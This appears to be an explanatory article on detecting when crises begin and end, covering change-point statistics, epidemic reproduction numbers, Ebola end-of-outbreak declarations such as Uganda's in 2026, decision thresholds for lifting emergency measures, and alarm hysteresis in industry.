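| Poisson counts: 0.2 a day normally, 2 in a crisis | 2.81 | 2.5 | 1.34 | 5.2 |
| Normal variable: standard deviation 1 normally, 3 in a crisis | 2.90 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 10.6 |
| Normal variable: mean shifts by 2 standard deviations | 2.00 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 3.5 |
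| Poisson counts: 2 a day normally, 0.2 in a crisis | 1.34 | 5.2 | 2.81 | 2.5 |

These approximations are rough when the delay is only a few days. Averaging over every possible sequence of counts in the clinic example gives a delay of about 3.5 days for the onset and 5.5 days for the end. The end still takes longer to detect, but by a smaller factor than the formula implies. The formula is less accurate for the onset because the evidence for it arrives in large, irregular steps.

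The first two delays differ because a quiet day can provide only limited evidence that the crisis has ended. A day with zero cases adds 1.8 units, the most any day can add, so the clinic needs at least four days to reach 6.9. Evidence for an onset has no such cap, because the number of cases has no upper limit. Four cases in one day add 7.4 units, enough to trigger an alarm at once, and about one crisis day in seven has at least that many.

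The cap is tighter when the crisis shows up as wider swings around an unchanged average, as with daily stock returns in a market panic. If the standard deviation triples, a reading five normal standard deviations from the average adds 10 units of evidence for a crisis, because it would almost never occur in normal times. But a reading exactly at the average is only three times as likely in the calm state as in the crisis, so it adds just log 3, or 1.1 units, of evidence for calm, and no other reading can add more. The end then takes more than four times as long to detect as the onset.

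If a crisis shifts the mean of a normal variable but not its spread, its end is no harder to detect than its onset. The divergence is then the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, which is the same in both directions. A nurse watching for a patient's temperature to rise by two standard deviations, and later to fall by the same amount, can expect to wait equally long each time.

When the crisis is itself a loss of signal, the asymmetry reverses and the end is quicker to detect than the onset. Suppose a remote pump normally sends two status messages a day and a broken one sends 0.2. A failure shows up only as a run of quiet days and takes 5.2 days to detect, while a repair shows up as a burst of messages and takes 2.5. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (KV, Baba and colleagues, 2025) studies a mixed case, in which a sensor on a machine reports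 by radio and a fault in the machine also worsens the connection. Because lost messages are then a sign of the fault, the test combines evidence from the readings that arrive with evidence from the failed transmissions. This works only if the operator knows how often messages get lost with and without the fault.

Reducing false declarations also adds more delay at the end of a crisis than at the onset. Making them ten times rarer raises log *g* by 2.3, which adds 0.8 days to the delay of the clinic's alarm and 1.7 days to that of its all-clear. With the swings in the second row of the table, the same reduction would add 3.5 days to the all-clear's delay.

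### When the crisis fades gradually

So far the crisis has ended overnight. Suppose instead that the clinic's case rate declines from 2 a day towards 0.2, and that the excess over baseline halves every seven days. After *t* days, the rate is

0.2 + 1.8 × 2^(−*t*/7)

Giving the CUSUM the average number of cases for each day shows roughly how it will behave. A day adds evidence for the end only if its rate is below 1.8/2.30, or about 0.78, because above that level the count fits the crisis better than normal times. The rate takes more than 11 days to fall that far, so the statistic stays at zero until then and crosses the threshold of 6.9 on day 24. A real series would cross earlier or later by chance, but this delay is far longer than the roughly five days after a sudden end.

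On day 24 the rate is 0.37, still almost twice the baseline, so the clinic has declared the return to baseline too early, even though it waited more than three weeks after the decline began. If a return means coming within 10 percent of the baseline, the rate returns only on day 45.

The test compared two possible rates, 2 cases a day and 0.2 cases a day, and selected the closer one, though neither was the true rate on day 24. The clinic can conclude only that the rate is closer to normal than to crisis, not that it is normal. A rate that stayed permanently at 0.5 cases a day, two and a half times the baseline, would also lead to an all-clear, after about 11 days.

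*Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) analyses a *dynamic CUSUM*, a test for changes that come in phases. It keeps a separate running total for each phase. The user has to specify what the data look like in each phase, but not how long the phase lasts. Each total can build on the largest total from its own or an earlier phase, and the test declares a change when any total crosses the threshold. The work was motivated by events such as a power line failure, after which the grid passes through several unstable states before it settles.

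Adding an intermediate phase of one case a day to the clinic's test makes the statistic start to rise near day 4 and cross the same threshold near day 20. In practice the threshold would need to be somewhat higher, since an extra phase adds another way to cross it by mistake. But the rate on day 20 is 0.45, further from normal than on day 24. Zou and colleagues designed the test to detect any departure from the original state, which here is the full crisis. It therefore helps an official who wants early notice of improvement, but makes a premature all-clear more likely if the official mistakes improvement for recovery.

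To show that the rate is close to normal, the clinic needs an *equivalence test*. It first decides how far above baseline the rate can be and still count as normal. It then assumes that the rate is at least that high, and declares a return to baseline only if so few cases would be unlikely under that assumption. Suppose it sets the limit at 0.4 cases a day, twice the baseline, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error. Eight days without any cases would be enough, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. But even at the baseline rate a case occurs every five days on average, so eight days without one are uncommon. Over 27 days the clinic can allow up to five cases, and if the rate is back at 0.2, it has a slightly better than even chance of passing.

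A stricter definition of normal makes the wait much longer. With a limit of 0.3 a day, the clinic needs about 80 days for a roughly even chance of passing. It must also decide in advance how many days to observe or require stronger evidence, because checking every day gives it many more chances to pass by luck. The equivalence test is slower than the CUSUM because it has to rule out rates only slightly above the limit, not just the crisis rate of 2.

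### Dating a recovery by running the data backwards

Someone who only needs to date a recovery after the fact can reverse the order of the data, so that the end of the crisis becomes an onset. Phillips and Shi do this for stock markets in *Financial Bubble Implosion and Reverse Regression* (2017). They use an existing test for bubbles, periods in which prices rise faster and faster instead of following the random walk of a normal market. For each month, the test fits a regression to many stretches of data ending in that month and checks whether any show explosive growth. When a bubble collapses, prices fall quickly at first and then more slowly as they approach normal. In reverse order, they rise from normal slowly at first and then faster, which is the pattern the test detects.

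They applied this to monthly Nasdaq data from 1973 to 2013. The ordinary test dated the start of the dot-com bubble to December 1996, and the reversed test dated its collapse to February 2000 and the market's recovery to December 2000. Recovery here means that prices had gone back to behaving like a random walk, even though the index kept falling until October 2002.

Their simulations also show that the ordinary test dates the end of a bubble's growth later when prices fall gradually. In series of 100 observations, the estimated date was one observation late on average when prices crashed at once, three late when they fell over ten periods, and eleven late when they slid smoothly over twenty.

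Reversing the data makes the recovery easier to date, but the analyst still has to wait for enough normal data to start from. Phillips and Shi describe the method as mainly retrospective. They also offer a real-time version, which repeats the reversed test as each new observation arrives, treating it as the end of the series. To detect a correction early, this version has to work with very short stretches of data, perhaps as few as six observations.

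### Why the decline of an epidemic can be quicker to detect than its return

The main evidence against the idea that endings are harder to detect comes from epidemiology. The *effective reproduction number*, or *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows while *R* is above 1 and shrinks while it is below. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) found that a fall in *R* from above 1 to below it, which they call control or suppression, can be detected 5 to 10 times faster than a rise in the other direction, which they call resurgence.

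They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases, with every case reported. For each day, they estimated the probability that *R* was above 1, first from the data available by then and again from the complete record. They defined the delay as the time between the dates on which the two estimates crossed a threshold of 50 or 95 percent. For resurgence, the delay was roughly one *generation time*, the average interval between one person's infection and the infections they cause.

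A resurgence is harder to detect than the effect of controls because it usually starts when there are fewer infections. The smallest possible standard error of an estimate of *R* is √(*R*/λ), where λ is roughly the number of new infections expected in the period if *R* were 1. Governments usually impose controls when infections are numerous. With λ at 400 and *R* near 1, the standard error is 0.05, so a fall to 0.8 is easy to detect. After a long decline, λ might be only 25, which raises the standard error to 0.2 and makes a rise to 1.2 hard to tell from chance.

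The speed of detection therefore depends more on how many cases there are to observe than on the direction of the change. Parag and Donnelly note that if *R* rises for most of the population while infections are still numerous, the rise can be detected without much delay. Likewise, in the clinic example, the change that led to more cases was quicker to detect. But the clinic's cases jumped tenfold overnight, whereas a resurgent epidemic starts from few cases and takes several generations to produce many.

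The simulations are limited because they assume that epidemiologists know the distribution of generation times and that it stays the same, and because they leave out the network of contacts through which people infect each other. The comparison also applies the same probability cut-offs in both directions, which does not guarantee equal rates of false declarations, whereas Lorden's approach would. But a five- to tenfold difference is large, and the reason for it, that small counts are noisy, doesn't depend on the particular model.

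Suppression is only a turning point, however. Suppose an epidemic is causing 1,000 new infections per generation when controls bring *R* down to 0.8. Epidemiologists might detect the fall within a generation, but new infections would take about 31 generations to drop to one per generation. By then, counts are at their smallest and estimates of *R* least reliable. To decide whether the last case has occurred, epidemiologists must instead calculate the probability that no more will follow. Parag and Donnelly's finding that people can quickly recognise the start of an epidemic's decline is therefore compatible with a long wait to confirm its end.

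Even the turning point can be false when a single *R* covers several groups. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* (Parag, Santillana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate is an average of each group's *R*, weighted by how many infectious people the group has. Suppose one region has 800 infectious people and an *R* of 0.9, and another has 200 and an *R* of 1.4. The average is exactly 1, and the next generation has 1,000 infections, as before. But if neither *R* changes, the fifth generation has about 1,550, because growth in the second region exceeds the decline in the first. An official who relaxed controls when the national *R* reached 1 would have done so at the start of a new wave.

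In the Italian region of Veneto, *R* was about 1 around 30 August 2020 because infections were falling in the province that had the most, while they were growing in most of the other six. Around 15 September, growth in some provinces cancelled out decline in others of similar size. The epidemic was not stable throughout the region until around 30 November.

Using the highest *R* of any group would avoid this error, but estimates for small groups fluctuate so much that at least one is nearly always above 1 by chance. In Veneto, this measure indicated growth throughout both late-summer episodes, so it would be useless for deciding when to relax. Parag and colleagues recommend a compromise called *E*, which weights each group by its own *R* instead of by its infections. In the example with two regions, *E* is (0.9² + 1.4²)/(0.9 + 1.4), or 1.2, which correctly indicates growth. Calculating *E*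 requires separate case counts for each group, which officials may not have, and the basic version ignores travel between groups.

*E* can also be below 1 while infections in one group are still rising. For example, if one region has an *R* of 1.1 and another has 0.5, *E* is 0.91, although infections in the first region are rising by 10 percent per generation. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* (Parag and Obolski, 2023), which introduced the measure, claims that a value below 1 ensures that local outbreaks are under control, but this is not strictly true.

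## Worked case: declaring a disease outbreak over

As an outbreak shrinks, health officials have to decide when the last case has occurred. For Ebola, a severe disease spread through contact with the body fluids of sick or dead people, they use a fixed waiting period. Epidemiologists have since calculated the risk of more cases after that wait and found it much higher in some outbreaks than in others.

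### The 42-day rule

The WHO recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The count begins when the last known patient has either recovered, as confirmed by two negative blood tests, or been safely buried. The 42 days are twice the longest incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms), which the WHO takes to be 21 days. The same formula applies to Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and to the respiratory disease MERS.

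Responders are unlikely to miss two generations of cases in a row, which is the reason *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) gives for the doubling. Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within 21 days. If responders miss that person, they can still detect the outbreak when the people he or she infected fall ill. If each generation consists of one case and responders detect 80 percent of cases, they will miss both generations 4 percent of the time. If they detect only half of cases, they will miss both 25 percent of the time.

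The wait is the same whether the outbreak ended with one patient or ten, and whether clinics report nearly every case or only half. Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020) add in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* that researchers usually estimate the longest incubation period from small samples, and that the rule leaves out rarer routes of infection, such as sex with a survivor who still carries the virus.

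The rules differ by disease. South Sudan declared a cholera outbreak over after seven weeks without a new case, while Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) waited six months before declaring their yellow fever outbreaks over. Nigeria declared a meningitis outbreak over in 2017 after weekly cases had stayed below its alert threshold for eight weeks. Nigeria's criterion was a return to baseline, whereas the Ebola rule aims to show that transmission has stopped.

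### Uganda's two end dates in 2026

Uganda declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola, on 15 May 2026. It confirmed 20 cases, of which 15 came from the neighbouring DRC and five were contacts and health workers infected in Uganda. The last patient infected in Uganda left hospital on 16 June. On 28 July, 42 days later, the health minister announced that the country was "Ebola-free" (allAfrica, *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak*, 2026).

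But another imported case had been confirmed on 22 June, according to allAfrica's *New Ebola Case Found in Uganda Two Weeks After Last Case* (2026), and the last imported patient did not leave hospital until 16 July. The WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention counted 42 days from that discharge and declared the outbreak over on 27 August.

MyJoyOnline's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak after 42 days without a* (2026) describes the July announcement as marking the end of local transmission. That claim is narrower than the minister's, but it was still premature, because an imported patient can infect a nurse as easily as a local one can. Someone infected just before 16 July could still have had no symptoms on 28 July. allAfrica's *Uganda Discharges Last Ebola Patient, Begins 42-Day Countdown to End Outbreak* (2026) reports that the minister himself said on 16 July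 that the country had to complete the full countdown. No new case appeared between the two declarations.

The virus could still return after either date. allAfrica's *Uganda Announces End of Ebola Outbreak, Yet Regional Risks Remain* (2026) reports that the DRC had confirmed 5,713 cases by 25 August and was adding about 500 a week. The August all-clear covered the chains of infection already in Uganda, but a single infected traveller could start another.

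### Calculating the chance of another case

The *end-of-outbreak probability* is the probability that no more cases will occur, given the cases so far. To derive it, suppose first that a single last patient infects a Poisson-distributed number of other people, with mean *R*. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of those infections that would normally be detected within *t* days of the patient's first symptoms.

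On average, *R* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) cases are then still to come. This number also follows a Poisson distribution, because sorting Poisson events at random into early and late ones leaves each group with a Poisson distribution of its own. The probability that a Poisson variable is zero is *e* raised to minus its mean, so

chance of more cases = 1 − exp(−*R* × (1 − *F*(*t*)))

The calculation can leave out later generations, because they can only occur if there is a next case. If several people could still have infected others, the exponential contains the sum of their expected numbers of further cases.

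If *R* and *F* are both 0.95, one last case leaves 0.0475 expected further cases and a 4.6 percent chance of at least one. With five such cases, the chance is 21 percent. The 42-day rule sets the same waiting period in both situations.

Epidemiologists usually find *F* from the *serial interval*, the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of someone that patient infected. In the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, it averaged 15.3 days, with a standard deviation of 9.3 days. The table uses a gamma distribution, the standard choice, with these values and an *R* of 0.95. It assumes that every case is reported.

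| Days since the last patient's first symptoms | Share of infections still to appear | Chance of more cases, one last case | Chance of more cases, five last cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 23% | 19% | 66% |
| 33 | 5% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 42 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| 57 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.8% |

The last row is roughly when the WHO would declare the outbreak over under its rule if the last patient recovered, because recovery took an average of 15 days in West Africa. If all the assumptions hold, the rule is very cautious.

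One of those assumptions is the value of *R*. Plank and colleagues estimated that in the 2018 outbreak in the DRC's Équateur Province, *R* was between 2.0 and 2.9 before a response team arrived and between 0.3 and 0.4 afterwards. They calculate the end-of-outbreak probability with the earlier, higher value, because declaring the outbreak over ends the measures that brought *R* down. When *F* is 0.95, one last case has a 2 percent chance of leading to more cases if *R* is 0.4 and a 13 percent chance if it is 2.8. But the higher value is probably too pessimistic if the last patient has already recovered, because most people who could still fall ill from that patient would have been infected while the measures were in force.

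### When a few people cause most infections

The Poisson formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect others. Ebola spreads less evenly, and so does Nipah virus, which can also pass from person to person. In a Nipah outbreak in Bangladesh in 2004, one religious leader infected 22 of the other 35 people who fell ill.

Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, model this with a negative binomial distribution. It has a second parameter, *k*, which is smaller when a few people cause a larger share of the infections. If contact tracers know that a patient has infected *a* people so far, the probability that this patient will cause no more cases is

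(1 − *p* × (1 − *F*(*t*)))^(*k* + *a*), where *p* = *R*/(*R* + *k*)

For Ebola, Bradbury and colleagues use an *R* of 0.95 and a *k* of 0.18. With these values and an *F* of 0.95, a last patient who has infected nobody so far has a 0.8 percent chance of causing another case, compared with 4.6 percent under the Poisson formula. A patient who has already infected three people has a 13 percent chance.

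The number of people a patient has already infected matters here because it helps to show what kind of spreader the patient is. Someone who has infected nobody in a month is probably one of the many who infect no one, while someone who has infected three may be one of the few who infect many. The Poisson formula treats everyone as the same, so under it this number doesn't help predict how many more infections will follow. Without contact tracing, knowing that spread is uneven helps little, and the chance for a single last case falls only from 4.6 to 4.1 percent.

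Uneven spread therefore often justifies an earlier all-clear. In the outbreaks that Plank and colleagues studied, it brought the date forward by one to two weeks. They warn that it also makes a mistaken all-clear more harmful, because a returning outbreak may grow very quickly if the next person infected passes the disease to many others.

### Likati, 2017

Bradbury and colleagues tested their method on an Ebola outbreak in Likati, a remote health zone in the DRC. Eight people fell ill between 27 March and 11 May 2017, and four died. Contact tracers had worked out who infected whom, so the researchers could calculate the end-of-outbreak probability for each day using only the cases up to that day. They compared the results with those of an older method by Hiroshi Nishiura and colleagues, which uses the same transmission model but not the tracing data.

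Officials declared the outbreak over on 2 July, 52 days after the last patient developed symptoms. By then the probability that it had ended was 99.8 percent by the method that uses tracing data and 99.5 percent by the older method, which does not. The tracing method had passed 99 percent on 22 June, ten days before the declaration, and the older method on 28 June.

The same calculation would also have given a false all-clear. By 17 April there had been only one case, 21 days earlier, and the tracing method put the probability that the outbreak was over at 96 percent. Seven more people then fell ill. The older method would have been less misleading, as it put the probability at 87 percent. The tracing method was similarly misleading in the Bangladesh outbreak, where it gave a probability of 98 percent just before the second case.

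Bradbury and colleagues suggest that both outbreaks may have been unlucky, that the assumed *R* and *k* may have been too low, or that some cases may have gone unrecorded, which is especially likely before an outbreak has attracted attention. The way researchers choose outbreaks to study could also explain some of it. With an *R* of 0.95 and a *k* of 0.18, about 72 percent of single cases infect nobody, and researchers rarely write papers about those cases. The method could therefore be right 96 percent of the time and still look wrong in most of the outbreaks that researchers later analyse.

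### Missed cases and imported cases

The calculation so far has assumed that the list of cases is accurate. Parag, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations*, examined what happens when it is not. They propose declaring an outbreak over on the first day that the probability of no more local cases reaches 95 percent. Their formula updates its estimate of *R* from recent cases and allows for uncertainty in that estimate. They tested it on 1,000 simulated epidemics for each of several diseases and patterns of transmission, and the declaration dates were generally close to those calculated from the true *R*. The errors were larger for diseases whose serial intervals vary widely.

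They then proved that under-reporting makes the declaration premature. This holds whether the reporting rate is constant or changes over time, as long as the recorded cases are a random sample and the analyst treats them as the full count. The formula leaves out the missing cases, even though those people could have infected others. In the earlier example, five final cases left a 21 percent chance of more. If clinics had recorded only two of the five, the official would have calculated 9 percent. The error is larger if the missing cases are the most recent ones, because the official then also starts counting quiet days too early.

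Imported cases cause the opposite error. Parag and colleagues proved that mistaking them for local infections makes *R* seem higher than it is, so the analyst declares the end too late. In Uganda's outbreak, the 20 people with confirmed infections passed the virus to five others in the country, so *R* there was about 5/20, or 0.25. An analyst who thought all 20 had caught it locally would have attributed every case but the first to spread within Uganda, giving an *R* of 19/20, or 0.95. With the West African serial interval, the risk from a single last case falls below 5 percent on day 22 with the correct *R* and on day 33 with the wrong one.

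There is no reason for the two errors to be the same size, so an official who knows about one can't rely on the other to cancel it. The remedy for both is to keep investigating after case numbers have fallen, when it is most tempting to send the investigators home.

### How much longer to wait when reporting is poor

Djaafara and colleagues used simulations to work out how long the wait should be. They generated 100 Ebola outbreaks for each of several scenarios, in which *R* was 1.7 for 90 days, then 1.0 for 40 days, and finally between 0.3 and 0.9 until cases stopped. They added undetected cases in the period between the last patient's first symptoms and recovery or death, and ran each outbreak forward for 300 days. Some scenarios assumed past patients could still infect others, while the rest assumed perfect isolation.

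After the WHO's 42-day wait, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46 percent in most scenarios. With an *R* of 0.6 and Poisson spread, reaching 95 percent took about 72 days from the last patient's first symptoms with perfect isolation and 107 days without it. The paper recommends a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's symptoms begin, then 90 days of enhanced surveillance before a final declaration. Counting from the start of that patient's symptoms also makes the wait depend less on the reporting rate and on how long the patient takes to recover or die.

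These results make the 42-day rule look much worse than the table above does, mainly because the simulation doesn't account for the days that pass without a reported case. To calculate the confidence on day 42, Djaafara and colleagues count every simulated future that has a case on or after that day, including those in which another case appeared on, say, day 10, although responders would probably have noticed that case and restarted the countdown. A rough calculation supports this explanation. With an *R* of 0.6, a chain that starts with one case has a 4.5 percent chance of reaching a fifth generation, which would take about 76 days, close to the simulated wait of 72. The Poisson formula, which does account for the days without cases, gives 29 days for one last case. The simulated waits therefore suit a place where almost nobody is looking for cases, but are too long where surveillance is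 good.

Two papers from 2025 handle missing cases more carefully by estimating how many infections there could have been on each date, given the reported cases. Plank and colleagues also allow for the delay between infection and report. They applied their model to the first COVID-19 outbreak in New Zealand, where the last reported case was on 22 May 2020. The probability of no future infections reached 95 percent on 1 June if officials had learned of every infection, and on 6 June if they had learned of only 40 percent. The government declared the virus eliminated on 8 June.

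The 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur had 54 cases, the last on 2 June, and was officially declared over on 24 July. Plank and colleagues modelled it with reporting rates from 80 to 100 percent and two incubation periods. The model reached a 95 percent probability that the outbreak was over between 22 and 30 July. Plank and colleagues conclude that this date is not very sensitive to the reporting rate.

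Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025) studied the same outbreak in *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* and found a larger effect. They calculated the risk of future cases at the start of each week, assuming that the response team left immediately and *R* returned to its earlier level. The table shows when this risk first fell below 5 percent.

| Share of cases reported | First week with a risk below 5 percent |
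|---|---|
| 100% | 23 July |
| 80% | 6 August |
| 50% | 27 August |

At 80 percent reporting, their date is at least a week later than Plank and colleagues' date. Checking only once a week explains some of the gap, and the two models also estimate infections and *R* differently. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups with different views of Ebola. The gap shows how much a calculated date can depend on modelling choices that an official would find hard to judge.

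Ogi-Gittins and colleagues also found that daily and weekly case counts gave the same date. A country with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend money on finding more cases than on reporting them faster, at least for a disease with a serial interval as long as Ebola's.

### Flare-ups in West Africa

Liberia declared its Ebola outbreak over in May 2015, but more cases followed. Djaafara and colleagues count three such declarations in Liberia in 2015 and 2016 before the outbreak really ended. They also list flare-ups in West Africa that began 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a country declared its outbreak over.

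The usual calculation of the probability that an outbreak is over would also have failed in these cases, which are often used as an argument for replacing the 42-day rule with such a calculation. A flare-up 51 days after a declaration comes at least 93 days after the last known patient recovered or was buried. Under the serial interval in the table, fewer than one infection in 100,000 takes that long to appear. A model using that interval would therefore have given a probability close to 100% that the outbreak was over.

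The danger came from sexual transmission, which the model left out. Ebola virus can persist in survivors, and Plank and colleagues note that sexual transmission may occur several months after recovery. Researchers can add this route to the calculation, but the result then depends on how many survivors carry the virus and for how long. More days without new cases soon after the outbreak provide little information about either number, because infections from survivors may take months to appear.

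It is therefore sensible to keep looking for cases after the declaration. All four flare-ups began within the 90 days of enhanced surveillance that the WHO recommended in 2015. Bradbury and colleagues report that current policy calls for at least six months. This surveillance helps responders discover a false all-clear sooner, though it cannot prevent one.

### A fixed rule or a calculated probability

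A fixed rule is easy to check because anyone can count 42 days, so an official who wants to reassure tourists has little room to argue. When Uganda's last patient left hospital, a health ministry spokesman called the remaining wait "all a formality", according to Pulse Uganda's *Uganda Ebola-free at last* (2026). Twelve days later the ministry declared the outbreak over by counting from an earlier patient. Officials can therefore bend even this rule, but anyone who knew the discharge dates could see that the ministry had done so.

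Officials who use a model have many more ways to reach a convenient date. In Équateur, assuming that clinics reported all cases instead of half would have moved the date five weeks earlier. Under that assumption, accepting a 5 percent risk of being wrong instead of 1 percent would have moved it another two weeks earlier. Each choice might be reasonable, and outsiders would struggle to prove that an official had made it for the wrong reason.

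Using a model also saves only a little time. It saved ten days in Likati at a 99 percent threshold, and two to nine days in New Zealand at a 95 percent threshold. Uganda could have saved more. With an *R* of 0.25 and the West African serial interval, the chance that the last confirmed case would lead to another had fallen below 1 percent by 28 July, so the minister's declaration was probably safe even though it broke the rule. The extra month reduced that chance to about 0.01 percent. But both estimates assume that responders had found every case, which the 42-day wait was partly meant to test.

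Models are more valuable for identifying outbreaks in which 42 days are too few, such as those with several last cases or poor reporting. Officials could treat the 42 days as a minimum and use the calculated probability only to extend the wait. They would wait a few unnecessary weeks in well-traced outbreaks like the one in Likati, but nobody could use an optimistic reporting rate to justify stopping early. Bradbury and colleagues suggest a declaration in two steps, with surveillance continuing until the probability passes a second, higher threshold. Whatever method officials adopt, they should decide which patients start the count and what reporting rate to assume while the outbreak is still active, before they know which choices would let them declare it over sooner.

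## Setting the threshold for the all-clear

Two officials can agree that a danger has a 3 percent chance of persisting and still disagree about whether to lift the emergency measures. One may be thinking of the people who would die in a new wave, and the other of the shops and schools that are still closed. The right threshold for an all-clear depends on how these harms compare.

### From a probability to a decision

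Let *p* be the probability that the danger persists, *L* the extra cost of a false all-clear, and *c* the cost of keeping the measures needlessly until the next decision. Lifting the measures costs *p* × *L* on average, because it does harm only if the danger persists. Keeping them costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average, because they serve no purpose if the danger is over. Lifting is therefore the cheaper choice when

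*p* < *c*/(*c* + *L*)

If a false all-clear does 19 times as much harm as continuing the response needlessly, the all-clear should wait until the probability that the crisis is continuing falls to 5 percent. At 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1 percent. An epidemiologist who declares an outbreak over at a probability of 95 percent therefore implicitly assumes a ratio of 19, whether or not anyone has compared the harms.

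Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the same reasoning to Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. They recommend protecting people when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss that would occur without it. This is the same threshold, since *L* above is that loss minus the cost of protection. They estimate that a three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person in lost output. They value a saved life at €800,000 or more, which they derived from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from the volcano. If evacuation would save the lives of 10 percent of the residents in an eruption, it would be worth €80,000 per person, and the threshold would be 8,000/80,000, or 10 percent. Doubling the value placed on a life lowers the threshold to 5 percent.

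Marzocchi and Woo argued against the habit of waiting for near-certainty before calling an evacuation. A volcanologist may hold back for fear of blame for a false alarm, even when the residents would find the risk intolerable. At the end of a crisis, fear of blame instead encourages keeping the measures in place, because if residents die after going home, everyone knows who let them return, but it is much harder to show when an evacuation had gone on too long.

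### When waiting brings more evidence

The formula compares lifting the measures now with keeping them for a fixed period. In practice, an official can often decide again tomorrow, with another day's evidence. Deciding when more evidence is no longer worth the delay is known as *optimal stopping*.

Let *c* now be the cost of one needless day of measures, and *d* the monitor's daily detection probability. Suppose that the monitor never gives a mistaken signal, and that a false all-clear costs *L* on whatever day it comes. Another day of waiting then helps only if the danger persists and produces a signal that day, which would prevent the mistake. The official should wait as long as

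*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

and declare the all-clear once *p* falls below *c*/(*c* + *dL*). Looking one day ahead is enough here, because each quiet day lowers *p* and so makes the next day of waiting less worthwhile.

Suppose that a false all-clear is as bad as 1,000 needless days of waiting. With a daily detection probability of 20 percent, the official should stop when the probability of danger falls to about 0.5 percent, which takes 24 quiet days from a starting point of 50 percent. With a daily detection probability of 2 percent, the threshold rises to 4.8 percent, which takes 149 quiet days to reach, whereas reaching 0.5 percent would take 263. The official should accept more risk with the worse monitor because each day of waiting is less likely to reveal that the danger persists.

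Paying for a survey or an inspection may be better than waiting longer. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) calculate two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, based on a test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and harms. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order the test only between them. Similarly, an official considering an all-clear has no reason to pay for a survey if no result would change the decision.

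Waiting can also protect people directly, which the calculation above leaves out. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, compares the cost of one more day of evacuation with the chance that a new eruption starts that day. With the Vesuvius figures, a day away from home costs about €90 per person, and being away when the volcano erupts is worth €80,000 per person. Residents could return once the chance of an eruption fell below about 0.1 percent per day, which is the earlier 10 percent threshold spread over three months. This comparison leaves out the cost of moving everyone a second time, which would justify a longer wait.

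Waiting for more evidence is usually more dangerous at the onset of a crisis than at the end. Marzocchi and Woo consider authorities who have enough evidence to evacuate but want to see the next volcanological bulletin first. When the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, they should evacuate now if waiting would leave more than another 10 percent of residents unable to get out in time. Around Naples, where traffic could jam, a delay of a day or two might leave that many behind. At the end of the crisis, residents are already out, so waiting for another bulletin prolongs the disruption but doesn't trap anyone.

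### One threshold, two different waits

Suppose an official uses the same 5 percent threshold for the alarm and the all-clear. A signal multiplies the odds of danger by 20, and a quiet day multiplies the odds that the danger is over by 1.24, as in the earlier example of a weak monitor. In normal times the probability of danger is 0.1 percent. One signal raises it to 2 percent and a second to 29 percent, so the official raises the alarm after two signals. At the height of the crisis the probability is 99 percent, and it takes about 36 quiet days to fall below 5 percent.

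The difference between the two waits is smaller than it looks from these numbers. If an ongoing danger produces signals on 20 percent of days, two signals take about ten days to arrive. The table shows how the threshold affects both waits.

| Threshold for both decisions | Signals needed for an alarm | Quiet days needed for an all-clear | Quiet days needed if each were as informative as a signal |
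|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 36 | 3 |
| 1% | 1 | 43 | 4 |

Most of the 36 days are needed because a quiet day is weak evidence that the danger has passed. With a better monitor, where each quiet day divided the odds of danger by 20, three quiet days would be enough. Some of the asymmetry would remain even then, because the odds of danger have to grow by a factor of 53 to reach the 5 percent threshold from below but shrink by a factor of almost 1,900 to reach it from above.

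This difference comes from the starting probabilities and the harm each error does. A false all-clear and a missed crisis both do far more harm than needless measures, so the official sets a low threshold, close to the probability of a crisis in normal times and far from the probability during one. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 percent. The odds would then have to change by a factor of 999 for an alarm but only 99 for an all-clear, so declaring the end would take less evidence than declaring the onset.

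### Deadbands, off-delays and latched alarms

A single threshold also causes trouble when a reading hovers around it. A factory alarm set at 100 degrees will keep switching on and off if the temperature wavers between 99 and 101. Engineers call this chattering. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands mention reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms a day.

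The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. An alarm with a *deadband* has separate limits for starting and clearing, so it might start at 100 degrees but clear only below 98. An alarm with an *off-delay* clears only after the reading has stayed normal for a set time. A *latched* alarm stays on until an operator resets it, which is possible only once the reading is back to normal, according to Rockwell Automation's *Reset latched alarms*. Latching prevents the alarm for a brief fault from clearing before anyone has looked at it, but the alarm then stays on until someone has time to reset it.

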